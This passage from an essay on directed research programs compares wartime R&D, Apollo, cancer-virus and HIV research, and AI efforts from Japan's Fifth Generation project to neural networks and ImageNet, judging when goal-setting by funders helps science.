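To measure the office's long-run effects, Gross and Sampat also matched its contracts to patent records and compared technologies and counties that had received a lot of its money with others that had received little. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which summarizes an early version of the study, reports that patenting in the heavily funded counties surged during the war, fell back to its old level and then began a long climb. By 1970 American patenting in the supported technologies was more than 50 percent higher than in Britain and France. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) summarizes a later version, in which each doubling of the office's share of patents in a technology cluster was associated with 30 percent more patents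 by 1970.

The growth seems to have been self-reinforcing, as skilled people and companies gathered where others in the same field already worked. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) offers preliminary evidence for this explanation, finding that the growth didn't depend on how much local patenting the government paid for after the war.

Much of the growth occurred in counties that were already strong in the same technologies before 1940. Some of these places, like the Howard Hughes appointees, might have pulled further ahead anyway. Britain and France also came out of the war in much worse condition. Even if the estimates are exactly right, they compare more research money with less. The same laboratories might also have become technology hubs if Bush had given them the same sum and let them pick their own questions.

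Gross and Sampat recommend the wartime model today mainly for crises that raise many urgent problems at once, such as COVID-19. The American government ran a successful crash program for vaccines, with parallel bets and early investment in factories, but had nothing comparable for treatments, diagnostic tests or school safety. Gross and Sampat are more doubtful about climate change in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023). Bush's office worked closely with the armed forces, which knew what they needed and would use the results. A climate program would have to satisfy a huge variety of firms and households, and would require far more cooperation between countries than the Allies achieved.

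### Apollo and its spillovers

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The mission was televised in July 1969, so the public could see whether it succeeded. The Congressional Research Service estimates that Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 fiscal years, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project.

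The engineering was extremely difficult, but it involved few scientific mysteries. Engineers could calculate the path to the Moon from Newton's laws, and a Soviet cosmonaut had already orbited the Earth when Kennedy spoke. In 1962 NASA could therefore choose how to get there largely by calculation, without building the alternatives. It decided to send a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit, because landing the whole ship would have required a much larger rocket. Crews then tested the plan in stages. Apollo 8 circled the Moon in December 1968, and in May 1969 Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the landing.

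Supporters of new moonshots often also promise economic benefits. These are hard to measure because NASA gave contracts to places with strong industries that might have grown anyway. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) addressed this problem by using declassified CIA documents about Soviet space technology to identify which American industries and counties already specialized in relevant fields before the space race. This approach doesn't depend on NASA's possibly biased choice of contractors (Florida State University, 2026).

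Research by NASA contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but the economic effects were "only modest," both locally and nationally. In a 2023 draft, Kantor and Whalley had called them "meaningful." The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, which covers 1947 to 1992, discusses why the spending didn't lead to long-term productivity gains.

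None of this counts against Apollo as a way of reaching the Moon. According to the magazine Astronomy, Kantor and Whalley aren't trying to judge whether the space race was worth it. Spillovers depend on who else can use a program's results, which is a separate matter from whether the program meets its goal. Apollo met its goal and seems to have done little for the wider economy, while the Navaho missile failed but helped the development of other weapons. A funder who wants a problem solved should therefore give little weight to a program's record of spillovers, good or bad. The two studies also can't be used to rank the programs, since one counts mainly patents and the other manufacturing output. Radar and electronics may just have had more potential buyers than lunar landers did.

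### Three rules for technical solutions

In 2008 the science-policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to say which social problems a technical program can be expected to solve. They compared vaccinating children with teaching them to read. As Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, summarizes the contrast, researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has improved vaccination far more than it has improved the teaching of reading. Sarewitz and Nelson drew three rules from such cases:

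1. The technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, while a reading method depends heavily on the teacher, the class and the child's home.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

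The Moon landing satisfies all three conditions. The rocket and lander accomplished the whole task, no serious observer disputed the result, and the engineers could build on working missiles and earlier orbital flights.

The bomb easily satisfies the second rule. It also satisfies the first, provided the problem is to produce a nuclear explosion. If the problem was to end the war, much of the link between cause and effect depended on decisions in Tokyo. The third rule fits badly. In 1942 there was no standard way of making bomb material, only laboratory methods that yielded tiny amounts. Seaborg's team had to scale up its method of extracting plutonium by a factor of about a billion. The rule concerns what is most likely, so one exception doesn't refute it. The leaders made up for the lack of a standard method with several expensive bets, which they could make because they understood the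 physics well enough to know what each plant had to achieve.

The rules' main omission is how quickly feedback arrives. It can be slow even on a problem that satisfies all three. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz sensibly limit the rules to screening technologies within a wider process of choice.

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy programs that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. People generally regard the energy programs as less successful. A new energy source has to compete on price with existing ones in millions of homes and businesses, so a prototype that works perfectly can still fail to solve the problem.

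### How much of the success came from direction

Critics of mission-oriented research reply that scientists pursuing their own questions did the hard part and that mission directors only collected the results. For the atomic bomb, this is largely right about the years before 1939, since Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without being ordered to.

The division between mission-oriented and curiosity-driven research is less clear in wartime programs. British military research produced the cavity magnetron. Under Groves and Oppenheimer, scientists worked out much of the chemistry of plutonium and the physics of implosion, which was new science as well as engineering. Directed researchers can evidently make discoveries when they know which gap they have to fill.

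There is a stronger case that direction sped up the work. German scientists discovered fission first, but their government never settled on a coherent strategy, and they ended the war little nearer to a bomb than they began it. The British had a plan but couldn't spare the resources. In the United States, the physicists who had made slow progress on small grants in 1940 were supplying designs for entire factories three years later.

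Funding, urgency and motivation changed along with direction. Gosling describes the American program as going from too little money and no deadlines to plenty of money and too little time. Scientists also had friends and relatives in the fighting, and Conant thought this made people outdo themselves. No historian can say how fast the same physicists would have moved with $2 billion and the same fear of Germany but without Groves. They would probably have moved much more slowly, because they would still have needed someone to build the factories, but that is a judgment about construction as much as about research.

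The effort also drew scientists away from other research, a loss not counted in its budget. By October 1941 the wartime research organization had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

These programs are therefore good evidence that direction can turn known science into a working device very quickly, but they offer little evidence that it beats free inquiry when the science is missing. To test that, a government would have to bring similar money and urgency to a problem whose basic mechanism nobody understood. The wartime effort to synthesize penicillin came closest to those conditions, and it had not succeeded by the time the war ended.

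## Cancer and HIV research

The American search for human cancer viruses had a detailed plan and a large budget, but nobody yet understood the basic mechanism of cancer. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH responsible for cancer, ran the search under several names, of which the best known was the Special Virus Cancer Program. Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, date it from 1964 to 1978. Its managers hoped to find a virus that causes cancer in people and then make a vaccine against it.

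### The search for a human cancer virus

Animal experiments gave good support to the idea that viruses could cause cancer. In 1911 Peyton Rous produced tumors in chickens by injecting them with fluid from another chicken's tumor, after filtering out the cells. In 1953 other scientists confirmed that Ludwik Gross had passed leukemia between mice in a similar way, and a few years later Sarah Stewart and Bernice Eddy isolated a virus that caused 23 kinds of tumor in hamsters. The best lead in humans was the Epstein-Barr virus, which seemed connected with Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer found in parts of Africa.

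According to Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, the program officially aimed to find out whether viruses caused any human tumors and, if so, whether vaccines could prevent them. This aim was more cautious than a bet that viruses cause most human cancer, which is how people often describe the program. Robert Huebner, its most forceful scientist, came close to believing that viruses do cause most human cancer.

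NCI took its management methods from the Defense Department and NASA, according to the historian Robin Scheffler in an interview with the Cancer History Project. Planners charted the path to a vaccine in five phases and three subphases, using connected boxes with labels such as "decision point". In *Special Virus Cancer Program*, an investigation for the journal Science, Wade (1971) found that the program's working scientists thought the charts absurd but harmless. The program's budget grew from $10 million in 1964 to $49 million in fiscal 1972.

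The contracts had more effect than the charts. Unlike an ordinary NIH grant, a contract paid for research that the government had specified, and NCI reviewed it every year. Three branch chiefs, including Huebner, each controlled at least as much money as the NIH panel that judged virology grants. Outside scientists sat on the groups that reviewed contracts, but a member who voted no had to justify the vote in writing, and an abstention counted with the majority. According to Wade, six of the nine members of Huebner's group held contracts from the program, two worked for NCI, and one was independent.

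In 1971 teams in Houston, Los Angeles and Washington each announced a probable human cancer virus. The Houston virus turned out to be a mouse virus, and the Los Angeles virus a cat virus. Another candidate, reported in 1975, was a mixture of monkey viruses that had contaminated the cell culture. Looking for virus particles in human tumor cells gave quick results, but they were easy to misread, and the program rewarded researchers for finding something.

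One virologist told Wade that the field would be almost as far along without most of the contract research. Another scientist thought grants could have paid for the same work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Nearly all of these critics were anonymous, and many academic scientists disliked contracts on principle, so these estimates should be discounted somewhat.

### The Zinder review

NCI's advisory board responded to the complaints by asking a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the program. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* described the committee's findings in March 1974. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committees that reviewed their own contracts. The program was spending $42 million a year on 131 contracts. They averaged about $320,000 each, roughly six times the average NIH grant for cancer-related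 virology. Zinder's committee thought that the program's targets had become fuzzy while its funds kept growing, and that it seemed to have become "an end in itself."

The committee blamed almost automatic renewal for the poor quality of some of the research. On paper, the program reviewed progress reports two or three times a year, but insiders had little to fear from these reviews. Howard Hughes did nearly the opposite, with infrequent but serious reviews.

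Zinder's committee still supported the goal. It thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, approved of NCI's level of spending, and wanted the program to keep supplying standardized viruses, cells and animals. It recommended phasing out all the contracts over three years and opening the money to competition from anyone, with scientists from outside NCI forming a majority of every review group. In effect, it wanted NCI to keep choosing the problem but have much less control over how scientists approached it.

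It also accused the program of assuming that most of the basic knowledge was already available. In its reply (reproduced in Cancer History Project, 1974), NCI denied ever thinking the problem would be easy and said its contracts were meant to add to grants rather than replace them. The contracts supported about 600 professionals and 230 trainees. NCI promised a new 60-member committee to judge the science. The program ended without a vaccine against any human cancer.

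### The National Cancer Act

The virus program was seven years old when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. The campaign for the Act had begun in the Senate, which set up a panel on "the Conquest of Cancer" in April 1970 and, according to the chronology in *Cancer Crusade* (2021), received its report that December. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. The Act gave NCI more authority and money. Benno Schmidt, a financier who had led the Senate's panel, put federal spending on cancer research at $180 million in 1970 and $589 million in 1974, though the second figure included money the White House had withheld the year before.

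Some scientists objected that the basic biology was not yet understood. Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University, who then held an $800,000 contract from the virus program, compared an all-out effort against cancer to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity. Others feared that money for cancer would come out of the budget for the rest of biology. "Cancer research cannot flourish in the midst of a biological desert," one critic said in remarks that The Cancer Letter printed. Schmidt replied that NCI was now spending more on basic research, which was a fair answer for NCI but did not address spending at other agencies.

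### The discovery of cancer genes

Researchers learned the missing biology during the 1970s, partly through the virus program. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that some tumor viruses use to copy their genes from RNA into DNA. The program was not funding either man at the time, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus. NCI then provided $4.5 million worth of virus to laboratories studying the enzyme. NCI officials told Wade that this work would have taken ten years with grant funding. Several virologists thought that grants would have produced slower but sounder research.

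Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, at the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to study the virus that Rous had found in chickens. The virus causes cancer through a single gene, *src*, which some mutant strains lack. Their group made radioactive DNA copies of the whole virus and mixed them with RNA from a mutant. Matching strands stick together, so the copies that stayed unpaired were copies of *src*. In 1976 the group reported that these copies also paired with DNA from healthy chickens and other birds, because an ancestor of the virus had picked up the gene from a normal cell.

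Huebner and his colleague George Todaro had proposed that cells inherit dormant cancer genes from ancient viruses. The San Francisco result supported their idea that healthy cells contain such genes, but indicated that the viruses had picked up the genes from cells. It also meant that tobacco smoke or a copying error could damage one of the cell's own genes and start a cancer with no virus present. Scientists found more than 30 other cancer genes in much the same way.

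Advocates of planned research and of curiosity-driven research both claim this discovery, and both kinds of research contributed to it. Varmus held research grants from the NIH and the American Cancer Society, a charity, and he recalls in *The Art and Politics of Science* that he and his colleagues had few difficulties getting funded. In papers from the early 1970s, the group also acknowledged a contract from the Special Virus Cancer Program. Bishop and Varmus chose the question themselves, and it was not on NCI's charts. But the program had supplied their field with money, trained people and purified virus. Without it, someone would probably have found the cellular gene, though perhaps some years later. Even Zinder's committee thought that ordinary grants could not have paid for the shared materials.

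The program had other spillovers. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* connects the growth of animal virus research after the late 1960s with the first methods for combining DNA from different organisms. Baker, who is not a neutral judge because he is a former director of NCI, argues that the program also gave scientists techniques they later needed to study AIDS. None of these spillovers was a vaccine, and a smaller program that awarded its research money openly might have produced most of them.

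The original idea was also partly right. *Are There More Human Cancer Viruses Left to Be Found?* lists seven viruses that cause cancer in people, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that they were responsible for about 12 percent of human cancers in 2002. Only one of the seven, HTLV-1, is a retrovirus, the family that uses reverse transcriptase and on which the program had concentrated. In 1983, Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany identified two types of papillomavirus that cause cervical cancer, and a vaccine followed in 2006. In a large Swedish study, women who had received it before the age of 17 had 88 percent less cervical cancer than unvaccinated women. The vaccine did almost exactly what NCI had wanted in 1964, but against a different family of viruses.

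### Why cancer deaths have fallen

The US cancer death rate kept rising for two decades after the Act. It peaked in 1991 and had fallen 34 percent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths, and attributes it mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Seventy percent of patients now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from 63 percent in the mid-1990s. Survival figures can rise just because doctors find tumors sooner, so the death rate is the more reliable measure.

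Smoking fell without help from molecular biology. In the 1950s researchers found far more lung cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers, and the remaining task was to persuade people to quit. In November 1973 NCI's advisory board passed a resolution on cigarettes and lung cancer and asked for publicity. The same issue of The Cancer Letter that covered the Zinder report noted that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution.

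Research on cancer genes eventually led to treatments. Imatinib, which blocks the product of a gene that scientists first found in a mouse virus, made one form of leukemia manageable rather than fatal for most patients. It reached patients in 2001, 25 years after the *src* paper.

### HIV drugs and HIV vaccines

HIV allows a closer comparison because many of the same funders pursued two goals against one virus. French scientists isolated it in 1983. The next year Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years.

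The first advances against HIV were drugs. A chemist had made AZT in the 1960s as a possible cancer treatment. It blocks reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that researchers had already identified by studying tumor viruses. In the main trial in 1986, 19 of the 137 AIDS patients on a placebo died within months, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. Untreated patients died so quickly that the researchers could compare deaths directly and did not need an earlier sign that the drug worked.

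The first early measure of HIV treatment, the count of CD4 cells, which are the immune cells that HIV destroys, misled doctors about patients who were infected but still well. The Concorde trial assigned 1,749 such people to take AZT immediately or to wait until they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92 percent of that group were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who had waited.

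By 1995, laboratories could measure the amount of HIV in the blood. Teams led by David Ho and George Shaw gave patients new drugs and found that the amount fell by half about every two days. The body must therefore have been producing and clearing huge numbers of viruses even while patients seemed stable. Suppose it produces ten billion a day, and one in 30,000 carries a mutation that defeats a particular drug. More than 300,000 resistant viruses would then appear each day. If a second drug required a separate mutation, about 11 viruses a day would resist both. If a third drug required yet another, a virus resistant to all three would appear about once in seven years. Real resistance is more complicated, but the calculation shows why drugs that failed individually could work in combination.

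The measure also predicted illness. In 1996 John Mellors and colleagues reported that 8 percent of the infected men with the least virus had developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62 percent of those with the most. Researchers could now compare treatments in months. In one trial of only 97 patients, the virus fell below the test's detection limit within 24 weeks in 90 percent of those on three drugs, 43 percent of those on the newest drug alone, and none of those on the two older ones. A trial of 1,156 patients then confirmed that the three-drug combination roughly halved the risk of AIDS or death. The US death rate from HIV fell 47 percent between 1996 and 1997. This was partly due to the new drugs themselves, called protease inhibitors, which had only just become available, but the blood test helped doctors learn very quickly how to use them.

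Vaccine researchers had no comparable test. A healthy volunteer has no virus to measure, so researchers had to vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who became infected.

| Trial | Main location | Years | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | United States | 1998–2003 | 5,403 | No overall protection |
| VAX003 | Thailand | 1999–2003 | 2,546 | No protection |
| RV144 | Thailand | 2003–2009 | 16,402 | 31 percent fewer infections (51 against 74) |
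| STEP | North and South America | 2004–2007 | 3,000 | More infections among vaccinated men (49 against 33) |
| HVTN 505 | United States | 2009–2013 | 2,504 | No protection (27 infections against 21) |
| HVTN 702 | South Africa | 2016–2020 | 5,404 | No protection (138 infections against 133) |
| Imbokodo | Southern Africa | 2017–2021 | About 2,600 | 14 percent fewer infections, possibly by chance |
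| Mosaico | The Americas and Europe | 2019–2023 | About 3,900 | No protection |

In 1997 President Clinton set the goal of developing an HIV vaccine within ten years and invoked Kennedy's promise to reach the Moon. The deadline passed in May 2007, four months before the STEP trial failed.

Researchers tried to find an early sign of protection. The STEP vaccine produced the intended immune-cell response in about three-quarters of the people tested, but it protected nobody. After RV144, the one trial with a positive result, researchers found that vaccinated people with more of a certain antibody had been less likely to become infected. They set targets for this and other immune responses, and a modified version of the vaccine met them all in a small South African study. That success led to the HVTN 702 trial, in which the vaccine had no effect. The failure doesn't prove that the antibody was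 irrelevant in RV144, because the new vaccine differed from the original in several ways and the RV144 result was barely statistically significant. But it shows that a team can learn little from meeting a target whose connection to the goal is uncertain.

### Whether the vaccine problem is simply harder

Many scientists would give a simpler explanation, that an HIV vaccine is biologically much harder to make. Most people who catch measles recover and are then immune, so a vaccine only has to imitate what the body already does. People almost never clear HIV on their own. The virus mutates constantly, hides its surface under a coat of sugars, and within days inserts its genes into the patient's cells, where they can stay inactive for years.

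The history of other vaccines supports this explanation. Doctors have used whooping cough vaccines for decades without agreeing on which immune response protects people. In 2020 the makers of COVID-19 vaccines also had no agreed early sign of protection, but they proved within months that their vaccines worked. Trials of drugs to prevent HIV also have to wait for infections, but in 2024 researchers reported none among 2,134 young women who had received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection. Waiting for infections is slow and expensive, but researchers can still recognize something that works very well.

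The lack of an early measure is also partly a result of the hard biology, since scientists usually learn which immune response matters by studying a vaccine that has worked. In two trials with 4,623 participants, reported in 2021, infusions of a single antibody failed to prevent HIV overall, but cut infections by about 75 percent for the minority of strains that the antibody could neutralize. This gave vaccine designers a better-founded target, although they still have to get the body to make such antibodies. Difficult biology therefore seems to be the main reason for the failures, while the lack of an early measure made each failure slower to discover and harder to learn from.

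### Can a science be steered before it matures?

In the 1970s the German scholars Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn proposed a general account of when outside goals can guide a science. They called this process finalization, from the Latin word for an end or purpose. A typical field begins with an exploratory phase, in which no theory is strong enough to organize it. A central theory then determines which problems matter and in what order, leaving little room for outside priorities. Once the theory is so complete that only a wholesale replacement could improve it, society's goals can direct how scientists develop it further. The publisher of *Finalization in Science* (2011), a collection of essays on the thesis, describes the German debate over it as lively and often bitter.

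Böhme and his colleagues thought that practical problems could attract money and researchers to a field still in its first, exploratory phase, as in cancer research, though the connection between the problem and the science would depend partly on luck. The usual summary of their view, that outsiders can steer a science only when its basic theory is mature, omits this point. The virus program fits their description well. NCI could buy virus by the gram and fill laboratories with trainees, but it couldn't plan when cancer genes would be discovered, and the program's results differed from what NCI had set out to get.

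Other cancer research suggests that good measurement and fast feedback can make up for some missing theory. In the late 1960s, doctors at St. Jude hospital in Memphis combined several drugs with radiation and cured about half of a group of children with the most common childhood leukemia, which had killed nearly every child who got it. The doctors had no theory of what caused the disease, but they could improve the treatment by trial and error because they could see within weeks whether the cancer cells had disappeared from a child's bone marrow, and within a few years whether the child had survived.

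The HIV drugs support the thesis. By the early 1990s, chemists knew what the virus's main enzymes did and could use the known shape of one of them, protease, to design molecules that blocked it. Vaccine researchers had the same detailed knowledge of the virus but lacked a theory of how to produce protective immunity against it. A single judgment of how mature HIV science was in 1995 would therefore have been misleading, because the field was mature enough to develop drugs but not a vaccine.

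Critics of the thesis objected that its supporters had never shown that any science is complete in the required sense. The reasoning can also become circular if people call a science mature only after a directed program has succeeded. A funder can avoid this by asking beforehand what a solution would have to do and which steps toward it nobody can yet explain. In 1964 NCI could have answered the first question with a vaccine, but nobody yet knew how a virus makes a cell cancerous or whether any virus did so in people.

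## Machine intelligence and protein structure

In the early 1980s the Japanese and American governments each launched a program to build machines that could reason. A much smaller group of researchers was pursuing machine intelligence by a method that the planners of both programs had largely passed over. Biologists trying to predict the shapes of proteins also worked in both directed and independent efforts at the same time. Historians seldom get to compare people who worked on nearly the same problem in the same decades under such different arrangements.

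### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted a project that would create new technology instead of catching up with the West. Its committees met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981, according to Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). They settled on computers that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and the ministry set up an institute called ICOT to develop them.

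The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer uses a language such as Prolog to write facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The committees counted each such deduction as one logical inference. They set a target of 1,000 processors making between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, at a time when a typical workstation made about 100,000. The project lasted 11 years and employed around 100 young engineers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million.

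The ministry left some room for learning by planning each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one. When researchers found that Prolog had no good way of running many computations at once, they designed a new language that had one. But the new language was still based on logic programming, the approach the planners had chosen before the work began.

ICOT nearly met its specification. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, which ran some programs dozens or hundreds of times faster than a single processor. Few people outside the project could use the results, because the main software needed ICOT's own hardware. The ministry then paid for two more years of work, partly to move the software onto ordinary computers.

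Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that an economist would have to call the project a total failure because its economic impact was "probably close to zero." He rejected that standard for basic research and thought the eventual impact might be enormous. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, likewise argue that the aim was never to make Japanese industry more competitive. This is a fair reply to complaints about sales, but the project's scientific approach also did badly, because the AI systems that later succeeded did not grow out of logic programming. Inferences per second measured how fast a machine could apply rules already written for it. Nobody had shown that computers failed to understand speech or pictures because they applied such rules too slowly, so the project could nearly meet its speed target without getting much closer to its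 goal.

### Strategic Computing

The Japanese announcement alarmed the US Congress and helped DARPA win money for its own program. DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It promised three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders manage a battle. Roland and Shiman's history, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002), put total spending at just over $1 billion by 1993.

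The two men behind the program disagreed about how much to promise. Robert Kahn, who had conceived it, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and then see which applications became possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought that Congress would fund only specific products with deadlines. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn felt that Cooper was imposing NASA's methods on research too uncertain for them. The program adopted three applications, as Cooper wanted, and the planners drew up interlocking timelines in which each application depended on advances in software, which in turn depended on new computers.

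All three applications relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. Existing systems had around 2,000 rules and applied up to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Faster computers could help apply the rules but could do little to help collect them. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, recounts that a medical system called MYCIN had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. The planners hoped better tools would speed up the work, but the tools never became good enough. The expert systems could make little use of the fast computers when they arrived.

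DARPA canceled the self-driving vehicle. The pilot's assistant passed a demonstration in March 1988, although it needed three hours of computing for a 30-minute flight, and the project ended a few years later without reaching an operational aircraft. The naval project produced two useful planning systems. A program for scheduling military transport, added later, reportedly saved enough during the 1991 Gulf War to repay all that Strategic Computing had spent on AI. DARPA's money also helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could work, though Thinking Machines, the best-known company building them, went bankrupt in 1994.

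In *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic thought it misleading to call such a mixed program a failure, because there were few measures by which to judge it. That is a reasonable judgment of the whole budget, but the program still missed its stated goal of machine intelligence, and the shortage of measures was part of the problem. Roland and Shiman counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme in ten years. They concluded that a leader can coordinate a project like Apollo when all the components exist or are within reach, but that Strategic Computing had tried to schedule components nobody had invented.

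### The exception in speech recognition

Speech recognition was one of the few areas of AI in which Strategic Computing met its goals, and DARPA ran it differently, setting a target but leaving the method to researchers. In 1971 the agency had asked for a system that could, within five years, follow connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and make errors of meaning less than 10 percent of the time. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich 2020) describes two teams at Carnegie Mellon University that tried different methods. One built a system in which separate modules, each using its own kind of knowledge, posted hypotheses in a shared workspace. The other used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which sounds are likely to follow one another. Both systems were influential, but speech researchers relied on the statistical method for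 decades.

In the late 1980s Charles Wayne, who managed speech research under Strategic Computing, gave every laboratory the same speech samples and compared the accuracy of their systems at annual meetings, which his office director called "bake-offs." By the fall of 1989 the Sphinx system could recognize a 1,000-word vocabulary from any speaker, with 94 percent accuracy and almost no delay.

The same sponsor funded research on speech and expert systems in the same years, and both groups had access to similar computers. The speech researchers used a common test and were free to change their methods, whereas the expert-system contractors all used the same method and had no comparable test. Speech may also have been the easier problem, so the comparison can't show how much these arrangements mattered, but it is closer than most in the history of large programs.

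### The neural network minority

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat," using layers of simple calculations instead of a list of rules. Adjustable numbers called weights control these calculations. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the right ones and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times.

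Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, devised an early neural network in 1957. About a dozen years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book suggesting that networks with one layer of weights, the only kind anyone then knew how to train, were hopelessly limited. Alspector and Dietterich partly blame the book for around 15 years of scarce funding. Interest returned in the 1980s, especially after 1986, when several groups showed how to train networks with more than one layer. In the 1990s, most machine-learning researchers turned to statistical methods with better theoretical foundations.

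Planners therefore don't deserve all the blame for the neglect of neural networks. Peer reviewers can deprive an unpopular idea of support about as effectively as a ministry can, and the second decline was largely among academics who were free to choose their methods. They had respectable reasons, since rival methods often worked as well or better on the computers and data of the time.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a nonprofit that funds long collaborations between scientists at different universities, approved a program on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The budget was reportedly a few hundred thousand dollars a year, around one percent of the Fifth Generation project's average annual spending. Members kept their university jobs and other grants, and used the institute's money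 mostly to meet, exchange students and continue their research. They were not asked to deliver a product. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a practical way to train neural networks with many layers, which drew more people back to the subject.

For the Canadian program, Hinton recruited people who already believed in neural networks, and they held to that belief as stubbornly as ICOT held to logic programming. But they had chosen the approach themselves, very little would have been lost if they had been wrong, and no other researcher had to join them. The case supports Isenson's advice that a field needs more than one funder.

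### How ImageNet changed the majority's mind

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who began the work at Princeton, led the construction of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that people recruited online had sorted by subject. From 2010 her group ran an annual contest in which entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organizers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organizers counted an error if none was right.

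| Year | Winner's error rate | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 percent | Hand-designed image features and a statistical classifier |
| 2011 | 25.8 percent | Hand-designed image features and a statistical classifier |
| 2012 | 15.3 percent | Neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7 percent | Neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7 percent | Neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6 percent | Neural network |

Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with an error rate about 11 percentage points below the next best team's 26.2 percent. Supporters of neural networks had argued for decades about theory and about how brains work without persuading most of the field. Now researchers who thought the method was a dead end had to explain its success on a test they had already accepted. Within two years nearly every team in the contest was using neural networks.

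The contest's scores overstated how capable the programs were. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same procedure, and the programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Their ranking barely changed, however, so the contest was still a reliable guide to which methods were better, which is what a field most needs when deciding what to work on next.

The planners of the 1980s would probably have failed even if they had bet on neural networks, because they would have lacked the computers and the data. The 2012 network trained for five or six days on two video-game graphics cards that together could do about three trillion calculations a second. Strategic Computing's planners hoped for machines that would run ten billion instructions a second. If we treat the two kinds of operation as equal, such a machine would have needed about five years for one training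 run. No one in 1983 could have collected a million photographs from the internet either.

### Military money and company programs

The US military also helped fund neural network research. The Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) grew out of a review that DARPA commissioned in 1987 to define a program in the field. In July 1988, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, a study for DARPA suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the agency initially committed only $33 million over 17 months, after which officials would decide whether to continue. DARPA opened a program on networks with many layers in 2009, three years before the ImageNet result.

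DARPA had also paid for one of the tests that helped revive neural networks. In the 1980s it sponsored TIMIT, a set of recorded sentences that speech laboratories could use to compare their systems. In 2009 Hinton and two students reported that a neural network identified the sounds in TIMIT more accurately than established methods. Military funding may have helped neural networks most by paying for shared recordings.

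After 2012 large companies took over much of the research and directed it more and more tightly. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's errors fell along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power increased. Managers could then use small experiments to estimate what a training run costing a thousand times as much would achieve. These predictions gave companies good reason to put hundreds of people and billions of dollars behind one approach. Programs of this kind produced the systems that proved major mathematical theorems in 2026.

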